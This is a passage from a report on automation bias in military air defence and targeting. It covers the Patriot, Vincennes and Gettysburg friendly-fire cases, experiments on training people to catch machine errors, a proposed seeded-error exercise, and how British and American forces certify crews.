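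From the autumn of 2005, the Army prepared a unit to test new software that was meant to correct many of the faults found in the 2003 war. The Army Research Laboratory observed that the unit was completing its scheduled training without reaching its performance objectives. During the test, crews made the same kinds of error as in 2003, and Hawley reports that friendly shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent". The new software had not made up for weak training, but the test couldn't show how much good training would have helped, because the crews hadn't received it.

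Eleven years later, Hawley reported that such errors still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gave no error rates for crews trained before and after the changes, so it is hard to say whether the Army reduced the problem or only made people more aware of it.

### The airliner and USS Vincennes

Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted wrong information, the crew of USS Vincennes misread correct information fifteen years earlier. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the data tapes from the cruiser's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered and reported.

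On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The airliner's normal route took it towards the ship. The captain, who was also directing the fight with the boats, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew reported |
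|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to about 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner | Increasing, as in an attack |
| IFF reply | A code in a mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The investigators thought the military code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the IFF query at the airport and left it there while the airliner flew on. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, people seem to have fitted later information to that label. The investigators concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

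The system made the airliner's movement harder to follow than the tapes suggest. Its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a crew member had to read the altitude from a small screen, remember it and compare it with the next reading. Later analysts suggested another possible cause. The ships' shared network had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number was then assigned to an American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked it up would have seen correct figures for that aircraft instead of the airliner's.

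The crew of USS Vincennes needed the habit of reading out two successive altitudes before anyone used the word "descending", rather than more distrust of computers. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. He was in less danger and had more attention to spare, but his judgement shows that the available information could support the right answer.

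### Practising decisions under stress

The Vincennes case led the US Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which ran through most of the 1990s. Its psychologists studied teams in simulations of a ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat.

In one experiment, Entin and Serfaty (1999) taught teams of naval officers to recognise signs of stress in each other and to change how they communicated as pressure rose. Members learned to pass on information before being asked, and leaders gave short, regular summaries of what they thought was happening. The trained teams performed better than they had before the training, and better than a comparison group. Such summaries give others a chance to object. If a leader says "F-14, descending", the person looking at the altitude can answer that the aircraft is climbing.

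Cohen, Freeman and Thompson developed a method for training crews to question an assessment they had already made. Officers imagined that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, and had to explain how the evidence could still look as it did. Once they had an explanation, they were told that it was wrong too and had to find another. Trained officers later identified more conflicting evidence than untrained ones. In the Tornado case, the exercise might have prompted the explanation "a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder" within a few seconds.

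Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), who were connected with the programme, also pooled 37 studies of stress inoculation, with 1,837 participants in total. In this training, people learn about stress, practise coping with it, and then perform under gradually increasing pressure. They found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance, with a correlation of about 0.30 between training and performance. If half of all participants passed a test, that correlation would correspond to pass rates of about 65% for trained people and 35% for untrained people.

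That effect is useful, but few of those participants were weapons crews, and many of the stresses were milder than a missile attack. The Navy's experiments measured performance in simulators, usually soon after training, so they are good evidence that people can learn these habits but weaker evidence that a crew will still have them six months into a deployment.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a November 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can engage targets automatically, but CSET argues that the services' different habits matter as much as the technology. Before 2003, the Army had made trust in Patriot's automation the norm. The Navy treated Aegis as a tool of the ship's captain, whose crew decides beforehand which functions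 to automate and under what conditions.

The comparison supports Hawley's view that an organisation can teach people to over-rely on a machine. But we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from training, because the services differ in many other ways. A cruiser has a large crew and a captain who is responsible for every shot, while a Patriot crew may be a few people in a van who can barely reach their headquarters. The Navy's approach also did not prevent one of its cruisers from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655.

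Weeks after CSET published its comparison, another Aegis cruiser shot down a friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, but both crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, and that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, though both had been failing for weeks. The aircrew could see the missile coming, and someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet for almost five minutes the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire.

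The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on duty didn't know that the IFF was faulty. Two decades after the Tornado was shot down, a crew had again taken a missing friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft, when the equipment was at fault. Trainers could prepare people for this by switching off an identification aid during an exercise without telling them, and scoring them on how long they take to notice.

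Investigators quoted by Task & Purpose found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They had trained and certified in "forceful backup", which means speaking up insistently when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, but they didn't use it. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training between the cruiser Gettysburg and the rest of the group, which had spent only seven of the previous 45 days together. People may find it easier to contradict someone they have worked with, and they need to know what normal looks like before they can notice that something is wrong.

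The investigators still held the captain accountable for a decision they called "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy removed him from command. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. It has not announced any measured effect on crews.

### Do these lessons apply to machine learning?

Two losses in 2026 might have provided newer evidence, but neither has so far. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed this to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggests a missile battery. However, Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a Wall Street Journal report that investigators suspected the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18.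 If they are right, the case is more about how pilots identify other aircraft than about supervising an automatic weapon.

The American military has also investigated possible friendly fire in the loss of an F-16 near Oman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet*. Nobody has publicly established who fired or why. No published inquiry appears to have traced an air defence shootdown to a classifier trained on data.

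Several of the older lessons apply however the software works. Friendly aircraft will outnumber missiles in most wars, whether a programmer wrote the classification criteria or a neural network learned them. Crews will still lose contact with headquarters, and matching reports from two batteries may still look like proof. Drills that reward only speed will teach people to accept whatever label the system displays.

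Other lessons are harder to transfer to systems that use learned classifiers. After the Tornado's loss, the British board could examine Patriot's criteria, find them too broad and recommend tighter ones. An instructor could then explain why Patriot might classify a jet descending towards the crew as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew could apply that explanation to aircraft they had never seen. A learned classifier may have no written criterion to explain, so the instructor would have to show the crew dozens of its mistakes, hope that they picked up the pattern, and collect a new set after each update.

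## Training methods for catching machine errors

Researchers have tested several ways of teaching people to catch a machine's mistakes. Almost all the participants were students or paid online volunteers, who worked with simulated life-support systems, blurred road photographs and pictures of moles, not weapons. The results are still useful to instructors who check what exactly improved. A course can help trainees catch more errors simply by making them reject more of the machine's decisions, right or wrong, without making them any better at telling a bus from a rocket launcher.

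### Letting the machine fail

The simplest method is to let trainees use the machine until it fails. In the 2008 study *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its work by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

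On the first day the students learned to find faults without the aid. On the second day the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half the students and missed two of the ten faults for the others. An experimenter told this second group how many faults they had caught. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

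Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Each group had about a dozen people, so the difference amounts to about six students. The trained students also checked more readings in quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14 in the other group, so they had more evidence to go on and weren't merely more suspicious. But the researchers did not report how often students suspected faults that weren't there, so some of the gain could still be due to suspicion.

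The advantage lasted only until the first real miss. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did equally well, because the warned students had learned from one failure what the others had learned in training. This is a good reason to use the method, since a first miss in a simulator harms no one, whereas a first miss with targeting software could mean that a family goes unseen.

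The effect was also narrow. On the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Earlier experience of missed faults made no difference. About four in five of the students who made the wrong repair had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed the wrong diagnosis, and the rest had looked at all of them. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more closely for faults the aid had missed.

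A drone crew that has practised rejecting mislabelled buses may be no better at searching the unmarked parts of the screen than before, so instructors have to make each function fail in turn, including the labels, the coordinates and the warnings that civilians are present.

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 participants in a similar simulation and tested them a week later. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test. A week is short compared with a deployment, so the effect of a single round of training with failures probably would not last through one.

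These experiments do not refute the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote that review two years after the spacecraft experiment, so he knew the results. Cutting missed faults from 80% to 18% is a large reduction, but it isn't prevention, and most of the same people followed bad advice shortly afterwards. The review also concludes that "simple practice" doesn't overcome complacency, and practice with a machine that always works could well increase it.

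Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. In the spacecraft experiment, students who had experienced omissions made fewer of them, at least the first time, which suggests that experience may help reduce omissions even where explanation doesn't.

### Choosing which errors to teach

An instructor with a few hours can teach only some of thousands of recorded mistakes. The most useful ones to teach are those that people currently accept, which aren't always the software's worst. If crews already ignore the software in fog, a lesson about its mistakes in fog won't change what they do. Wood's handlers would look for weak spots by trying to break the system, and computer scientists have written algorithms that find them in data.

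*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts from a simple model of how people learn. Someone who meets a new case remembers similar cases and applies their lessons. If nothing similar comes to mind, they fall back on habit.

The algorithm needs a set of cases with known answers, the software's answer to each, and an estimate of how often people get each one right unaided. For every case, it calculates whether the person or the software is more likely to be right. It then finds the example that would remove the most errors if a simulated learner applied its lesson to all similar cases, adds it to the course, and repeats the search.

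In the strictest version, the same choice must be right for every case that counts as similar to an example. The researchers prove that this version achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement from the best set of examples. The proof holds only if people learn as the model assumes.

The method worked less well with real people. The researchers taught 50 online workers with nine examples, using a simulated AI that was always right about some topics and always wrong about others. After each example, the workers saw the correct answer, two contrasting cases and a list of typical words, and wrote their own rule. For each of the 15 questions that followed, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They scored 58.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 57.6 for an untaught group. The comparison slightly favours the untaught group, because only those workers could see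 the AI's answer before choosing.

Half of the taught workers wrote the right rules, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good only at musicians. The gap doesn't prove that the rules helped, because more able workers may both write better rules and answer better. The taught workers did better than the untaught when they answered for themselves, but they also handed more questions to the AI when it was wrong. This suggests that instructors should check whether trainees have understood the lesson before they use it.

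### Writing the rules for them

Since so many people drew the wrong lesson, the next version supplied it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that writes plain-language rules about when to use an AI's answer. They tested it on people looking for traffic lights in blurred road images. It works in five steps:

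1. The researchers have people do the task alone and then with the AI, without any training, and record their answers and when they use the AI's.
2. The program turns each image into a long list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists.
3. It searches for a group of similar images in which one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would remove the most errors.
4. It adds that group and its rule to the course, then searches for the next one, up to a set number.
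5. A language model describes each group in words. The program finds an image outside the group that fits the description well and one inside that fits badly, and the language model uses both to correct the description.

In the third step, the program compares each possible rule with what people already do:

gain = errors under present habits − errors if everyone followed the rule

Suppose a force has 100 recordings of farm lorries at dusk. The software labels 40 correctly, people working alone get 70 right, and crews follow the software on 80. If crews are equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, they make about 54 mistakes (60% of 80, plus 30% of 20). Teaching them to ignore the software on such recordings would reduce that to 30, or 24 fewer. On 100 recordings of clear roads at noon, suppose the software gets 95 right, people get 90 right, and crews follow the software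 on 90. Under the same assumption, teaching them to follow it every time would prevent only half a mistake on average, far fewer than the lesson about dusk.

The program also rejects groups that are too small or too large, and those in which too many images call for the opposite choice. The fifth step matters because the first description is often too broad. For one group of images, the language model first described highways at night in various kinds of weather. The program found that an image of a city street full of cars at night matched this description too closely, and the language model eventually settled on "clear and uncongested" highways.

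Each lesson covers one group. The trainee judges an image while seeing the AI's answer, finds out which answer was right, and then reads the rule and browses similar images. The trainee repeats any lessons they got wrong.

About 50 people took part in each condition. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions:

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
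|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain over untaught people. People who had the lessons also chose the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images compared with 16.5% without lessons, so the improvement can't have come from general suspicion of the AI. They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds an image instead of 7.8.

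The lessons had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was little to teach because the AI was so much better than the people, and that its explanations often indicated when it was uncertain. On both tasks, every group had already read a card with the AI's accuracy overall and in different conditions, so the traffic-light lessons helped beyond what a limitations sheet would provide.

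The researchers tested people only immediately after the lessons. An armed force would need hundreds of recordings in which someone had confirmed what each vehicle was, and would have to run the program again after every software update. It also couldn't teach all the rules unchanged. A rule to "use the AI" in fog might improve average accuracy, but an operator who followed it without looking would not have verified the target. The better lesson for fog would be to use another sensor.

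### Telling people about the limits

It would be much cheaper to only tell people what the software does badly than to train them further. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 people in Britain, using an AI that examines photographs of skin for melanoma. Each group was introduced to the AI differently. One group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, doubtful ones or one of each. A fifth group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate those predictions were.

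Seeing good or bad examples made no difference. Learning about the AI's limits changed some ratings, but not consistently. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in how closely people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's real performance, while which set of 15 cases they saw explained about 31%. The researchers conclude that experience of real cases matters more than advance information.

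That conclusion may be too strong. The average trust rating was about 70%. If everyone rates an AI at 70%, only people who see a set in which it is right 70% of the time will look well calibrated, even though nobody has learned anything. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in trust ratings.

People's calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising because nobody told them which predictions were correct. A drone operator who never learns what was under the trees is in much the same position. The experiment also measured ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show whether people catch more errors after hearing about a system's limits.

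Short AI lessons have also had mixed results. In a randomised experiment by Chiang and Yin (2022), some brief tutorials helped people who were already good at the task rely on a model more appropriately. People who were poor at the task didn't change how they relied on the model. If that holds for targeting, teaching operators to recognise vehicles should come before teaching them about machine learning. The finding also fits Horowitz and Kahn's evidence that a little general knowledge of AI doesn't protect people from bad advice.

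### Deciding before seeing the advice

A force can also have the software draw a plain box around a vehicle and show its label only after the operator has recorded what the vehicle is. This should help operators tell correct labels from wrong ones, because they judge the vehicle independently of the label and any disagreement is evidence of a possible error. Ventura and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that committing to an answer first can reduce over-reliance on software, even when the software also gives explanations.

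The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who had 199 online participants choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these checks than with ordinary explanations. But they disliked the most effective designs most, and the checks were more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking. Operators who dislike a check will look for ways around it, such as typing "launcher" every time to bring up the label.

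Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's advice isn't a strong protection by itself. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test and Holbrook and colleagues' drone test did this, but they often changed their answers to match the advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped a little. If an operator's answer differs from the machine's label, the procedure should require a second look at the vehicle before the operator chooses between them. The drone test didn't allow a second look.

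The crystal-ball exercise from the US Navy's stress research is another forced check, since it makes officers explain how their assessment could be wrong, and one of the few methods that researchers have tried on military officers. Like the plain box, it takes time. A force could require it for every target when there are twenty minutes to decide, but probably only for targets near buildings or people when there are twenty seconds.

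A forced check works as long as the procedure is in force, so it doesn't depend on people remembering what they learned in a course. But a commander under pressure may suspend it when the workload is highest.

### Live feedback on trust

Trust can drift during a shift, when no instructor is there to correct it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, published in September 2026, describe a chatbot that tries to correct users' trust while they work. At each step it calculates

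gap = H − M

where H is an estimate of the user's trust and M is an estimate of how trustworthy the system is, both between 0 and 1. H depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer and partly on the user's ratings. M starts from the language model's score on a general knowledge test, and changes when a hidden observer records something good or bad about an answer. If the gap exceeds a threshold of between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the task, the screen tells the user to verify the output carefully. If it falls below minus the threshold, the screen says that the user can rely on the system.

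In one session on a legal task, the gap between the user's trust (H) and M began at 0.658 − 0.925 = −0.267, which the program classed as too little trust before the user had seen any answers. Later, two flawed answers lowered M to 0.492 while H had risen to 0.876, leaving a gap of 0.384, which counts as far too much trust. H fell to 0.650 at the next step, which suggests that the user had noticed the second flaw.

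Fifteen people used the system for a total of 144 steps. The warning to verify had very little effect. When it appeared alone, H stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. This suggests that a permanent "check the target" banner on a weapon's screen may also do little.

Correcting the chatbot's answers looked more effective, and narrowed the gap in all six cases where users trusted it too much. But the program counts a corrected answer as evidence in the machine's favour, so M rises automatically and the gap can close even if the user is no more careful than before. Ding and colleagues did not design the study to show cause and effect, and they acknowledge that the two estimates miss distinctions that users made.

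The message about too little trust would be dangerous in a weapon. Every session began with it because M started at 0.925, a score from a general test unrelated to the task. An operator who was rightly wary of a recogniser on the first day of snow would have read that the system was reliable. To set M properly, a force would need to know how accurate the software was in that snow, and it could then display that figure or switch the software off without estimating anyone's trust.

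Benk and Sokol point out that trusting a machine is only one way to deal with uncertainty. In their example, a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail could take the path an app recommends, wait for the fog to clear, or turn back. An operator can likewise wait for a second drone, and a trust meter doesn't help with that choice. The meter may be more useful after a shift, when an instructor can compare what the crew accepted with what turned out to be right.

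### An exercise with seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a machine mistake that instructors place in an exercise to test whether a trainee catches it. The missed faults in the spacecraft simulation were seeded errors. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the method on crews who supervise weapons. The evidence is better for debriefs, in which people review their performance afterwards. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples of people and teams, some of them military, and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average.

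An exercise for operators of the imaginary launcher recogniser could use recorded drone video. Someone must have confirmed independently what each vehicle was, and the mistakes should be ones that the current software version really makes, because invented mistakes may be too easy to spot. A half-day session could contain the following:

| Material | Number | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers that the software marks correctly | 80 | Accept |
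| Lorries and buses that it marks as launchers | 12 | Reject |
| Decoys that it marks as launchers | 4 | Reject |
| Former military sites that an old record lists as targets | 4 | Reject |
| Unmarked scenes that contain a launcher or a group of people | 10 | Report what the software missed |
| Unmarked scenes with nothing in them | 10 | Report nothing |
| Launchers beside clinics, schools and similar places | 5 | Discuss afterwards, no score |

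The training includes unmarked scenes because people who practise spotting wrong labels don't necessarily get better at noticing missing ones. Trainers don't score the last group because those strikes depend on a judgement about proportionality, but a legal adviser can lead a discussion of them.

Trainees get sixty seconds for half of the material and twenty for the rest, in random order, while answering radio calls. They may accept, reject or ask for another look, which brings up a second camera angle after a delay. Without that third option, the exercise would teach them to guess. Instructors shouldn't reveal how many errors there are, and should sometimes run a session without any to find out who objects out of habit.

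Sensitivity, which takes account of needless overrides as well as missed errors, can show what a course has changed. Suppose two trainees start with the same result on the 100 recommendations and each take the exercise again, with new footage, after a week of training:

| | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trainees, before training | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
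| First trainee, after training | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Second trainee, after training | 16 | 20 | 1.5 |

Both trainees now catch four more errors, but only the first has become better at telling errors from sound targets. The second has become more suspicious and refuses a quarter of the sound targets. One result isn't conclusive, because with only 20 errors, someone who catches 80% in the long run could easily catch 13 one day and 19 the next. The instructor should judge the course by the whole group's results before judging any individual.

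One wrong recommendation in five may also be far more than the crew will meet in service. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when one image in 100 did. A session full of errors will therefore overestimate how well crews do with software that seldom fails. A second session could be a dull three-hour watch with 200 recommendations, two of them wrong. Two errors are too few to score one trainee, but 30 trainees would together face 60, which could be used to score the group.

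During the review, the instructor should ask trainees what they saw before playing the recording, since people sometimes remember evidence that wasn't there. The system should also log which views each trainee opened. In the spacecraft experiment, Bahner and colleagues found that students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, when the aid was right, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked 49%. Logs from routine targets may therefore show which trainees are likely to accept a bad target.

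The instructor can also use the logs to choose a remedy. A trainee who never opened the thermal view needs to practise the checks. One who opened it, saw a cold engine and still accepted the target either can't interpret the image or is reluctant to object. The review should also cover valid targets that trainees refused, so that they don't learn that refusing has no consequences.

To find out whether the training works and lasts, the force could have a second group practise for the same number of hours with an aid that makes no mistakes, then test both groups again three months later on new footage. It should also repeat the test after major software updates. The trial would be small by military standards and would involve the people whose performance matters.

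### Better screens and slower decisions

Training should also be compared with other ways of catching errors. Mozannar and colleagues compared lessons with displaying the relevant rule on screen beside the AI's answer. On traffic lights, accuracy was 82.6% after lessons alone and 81.4% with on-screen rules alone, a difference within the margin of error. People who had both were no more accurate (79.9%), and they used the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% after lessons alone. On exam questions, the on-screen rules seemed to do harm, and people took about six seconds longer over each question. A rule on the screen may encourage people to follow it instead of examining the picture.

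Other changes to the screen might help more. In the spacecraft simulation, students had to click to see each reading, which vanished after ten seconds. A targeting display could instead keep the thermal image, the date of the last picture and the map record beside each label, so that the operator could check them at a glance. Fewer operators might then need training, although those who still overlooked this information would need it.

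Extra time can help a crew as much as a good course if they use it to get new evidence. In signal detection theory, a second look that is independent of the first and equally informative multiplies sensitivity by the square root of two. That would raise a sensitivity of 1.5 to about 2.1, the same improvement that the first trainee made in a week.

None of these experiments compared the benefit of training with that of a slower tempo, but the seeded exercise could. Suppose untrained crews catch 12 of the 20 errors when they have twenty seconds for each recommendation and 15 when they have sixty, while trained crews catch 14 and 18, with no change in needless refusals. The extra forty seconds would help untrained crews catch three more errors and trained crews four more, while training would help crews catch two more at twenty seconds and three more at sixty. A commander could use those figures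 to decide whether the faster tempo justified missing more errors.

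## How training requirements are set, certified and recorded

An exercise with planted errors helps a force only if someone requires it, sets a pass mark and keeps the results. British and American forces already have procedures for this and use them for ordinary military jobs as well as weapon crews.

### From a need to an approved course

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Individual Training* (2024), a volume of its training policy JSP 822, sets out the British procedure, known as the Defence Systems Approach to Training. The procedure starts with a statement of requirement, a claim that people need some new knowledge or skill. If the Army bought the imaginary launcher recogniser, the statement would most likely come from the command that would use the software. The statement goes to the training requirements authority, which represents the end user. This is often a two-star post (major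 general or equivalent), though the holder commonly delegates the work to someone who knows the subject better. The authority must decide whether to start a training needs analysis.

A *training needs analysis* is a structured study of what people must learn to do a job and how best to teach them. It may consist of one interview or take several months. In the first stage, analysts may conclude that training won't solve the problem. If operators accept wrong target labels because the screen hides the thermal image, the analysts should recommend a better screen and end the analysis.

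If people need training, the analysts break the job into duties, tasks and sub-tasks, and rate each task for difficulty, importance and frequency. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is difficult, important and, if the software is good, rare. An analyst who watched crews for a week might never see it happen and could leave it off the task list. That would be serious, because the course, the test and the certificate are all based on the list.

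The requirements authority uses this list to write a role performance statement, which gives the performance, conditions and standard for each task. For the recogniser, one entry might require operators to watch drone video of farmland in daylight and reject vehicles that the software wrongly marks as launchers, with twenty seconds for each vehicle. The standard might be to catch at least 90% of the errors and reject no more than 10% of the sound recommendations. An entry such as "operate the recogniser in accordance with the manual" would be easier to write, but a trainee could meet it by approving every recommendation.

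The analysts then compare the statement with existing courses, work out what is missing, and weigh the cost and realism of different ways to teach it. Once a steering group endorses their report, designers write the objectives and the assessment strategy. The package needs a training authorisation document, which is in effect a contract between the requirements authority, the delivery authority responsible for the training, and the school or unit that teaches it. Teaching may not start until a customer executive board endorses this document.

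| Document | Who writes it | Who approves or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of requirement | Usually the customer or a command | The requirements authority decides whether to act |
| Role performance statement | The requirements authority | The requirements authority authorises it |
| Training needs report | Analysts, usually led by the requirements authority | The steering group |
| Objectives and assessment strategy | Course designers | The requirements authority |
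| Authorisation document | The requirements authority | All three parties sign; the board endorses it and reviews it at least every five years |
| Quality manual and records | Usually the school and the delivery authority | The board endorses the manual; auditors from the school and the delivery authority check compliance |

The requirements authority also has to evaluate whether the training produces people who can do the job. The UK Ministry of Defence insists that this authority be separate from the delivery authority, which makes it harder for the people who run a course to lower the standard so that more trainees pass.

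Five years between reviews may suit a course on driving lorries, but a recogniser's software could go through dozens of versions in that time. The analysis and design steps are compulsory only for new training requirements. The quality of the result also depends heavily on the analysts, and the Defence Academy's *Training needs analysis* course for them lasts five days.

### The Patriot gunnery tables

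The US Army's method for designing training is called the Systems Approach to Training. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain how it should work for air defence. Trainers use a job and task analysis to list the skills crews need, turn those skills into learning objectives, and use the objectives to decide what goes into each simulated battle. If crews have to learn to spot a false track, some scenarios must contain one. Trainers then define how to measure each performance and what counts as acceptable.

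Their example is a certification programme from one Patriot battalion. It has twelve stages, called gunnery tables, and the simulated air battles become harder as crews progress:

| Tables | Who has to pass | Difficulty of the air battle | Deadline after joining the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I to IV | Individuals | Level 5 | 90 days |
| V to VIII | Crews | Level 11 | 180 days |
| IX to XII | Crews | Level 16 | 270 days |

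For Table VIII, a crew must scout and occupy a site, move and set up the equipment, fight hostile aircraft and ballistic missiles, reload, and run a command post. Table XII has the same seven tasks, with a more intense battle. Neither list requires the crew to recognise a friendly aircraft that the system has misidentified, though an evaluator could put one into a scenario.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's board of inquiry criticised the "limited standard" of Patriot training. According to Hawley and Mares, the board meant Table VIII certification, which air defenders often told them amounted to a learner's permit. Yet the same certificate qualifies a Patriot unit to deploy. A master evaluator at Fort Hood told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that it shows a unit is ready for a real mission anywhere in the world. The U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight* says a battery was the first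 in the Pacific to complete Table XII, so other units there had presumably been relying on lower certificates.

Hawley and Mares warn commanders not to confuse "certified" with "qualified". Israel requires at least 31 months of training and unit experience before it fully certifies a Patriot tactical control officer, who runs the crew. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports need 28 to 40 months. The battalion's programme takes nine months to reach its last certificate. These comparisons show that other organisations think the work takes longer to learn, but not how many mistakes the extra time prevents.

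The examiner's independence also matters. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) reports that batteries assigned the job of trainer as an additional duty, often with little preparation. In one case it went to a specialist, a junior enlisted soldier, who had a knack for teaching. A battery needs at least two certified crews to count as ready, which gives its commander a reason to want them to pass.

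An outside team certifies crews before an overseas mission. It runs three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and matching the enemy, airspace and rules of engagement of the mission. Observers sit with the crews and listen to their radio circuits, and the simulation's operators can add a surprise at short notice. Certification can take up to two weeks. This is a much better test than a battery could give itself, but the published account omits how many wrong identifications a crew faces and how many it may miss.

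### How many seeded errors a test needs

Army warrant officers on the basic Patriot course must score at least 80% in every exam and in a practical air battle, according to Graves and colleagues. A percentage like this can be a very poor measure of how well students catch machine errors, because the number of errors in the test matters as much as the mark.

Suppose a certificate is meant to show that an operator catches at least 90% of wrong labels. An operator who catches exactly 90% in the long run will catch all of n seeded errors with a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself n times. For 95% confidence that a perfect score isn't luck, that probability must be no more than 5%:

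0.9^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest test that satisfies this has 29 errors, which such an operator would catch in full 4.7% of the time. If the examiner allows one miss, the calculation also has to include the chance of missing exactly one:

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

This takes 46 errors. Smaller tests support much weaker claims:

| Seeded errors | Caught | Long-run catch rate shown with 95% confidence |
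|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | At least 34% |
| 5 | 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 | 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 | 29 | At least 90% |
| 46 | 45 | At least 90% |

If a test has five seeded errors and a pass mark of 80%, an operator who catches only half of all errors will pass about 19% of the time, or 46% if the course allows two retakes. Even a perfect score on the 20 wrong recommendations in the half-day exercise described earlier would not be enough to show that an operator catches 90% of errors.

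Longer tests, by contrast, fail many good operators. Someone who really catches 95% of errors has a 23% chance of passing the test with 29 errors and a 32% chance of passing the one with 46. With 100 errors and four misses allowed, the chance is still only 44%. A force that wants proof that each person catches 90% of errors therefore needs either operators who are considerably better than that or very long tests.

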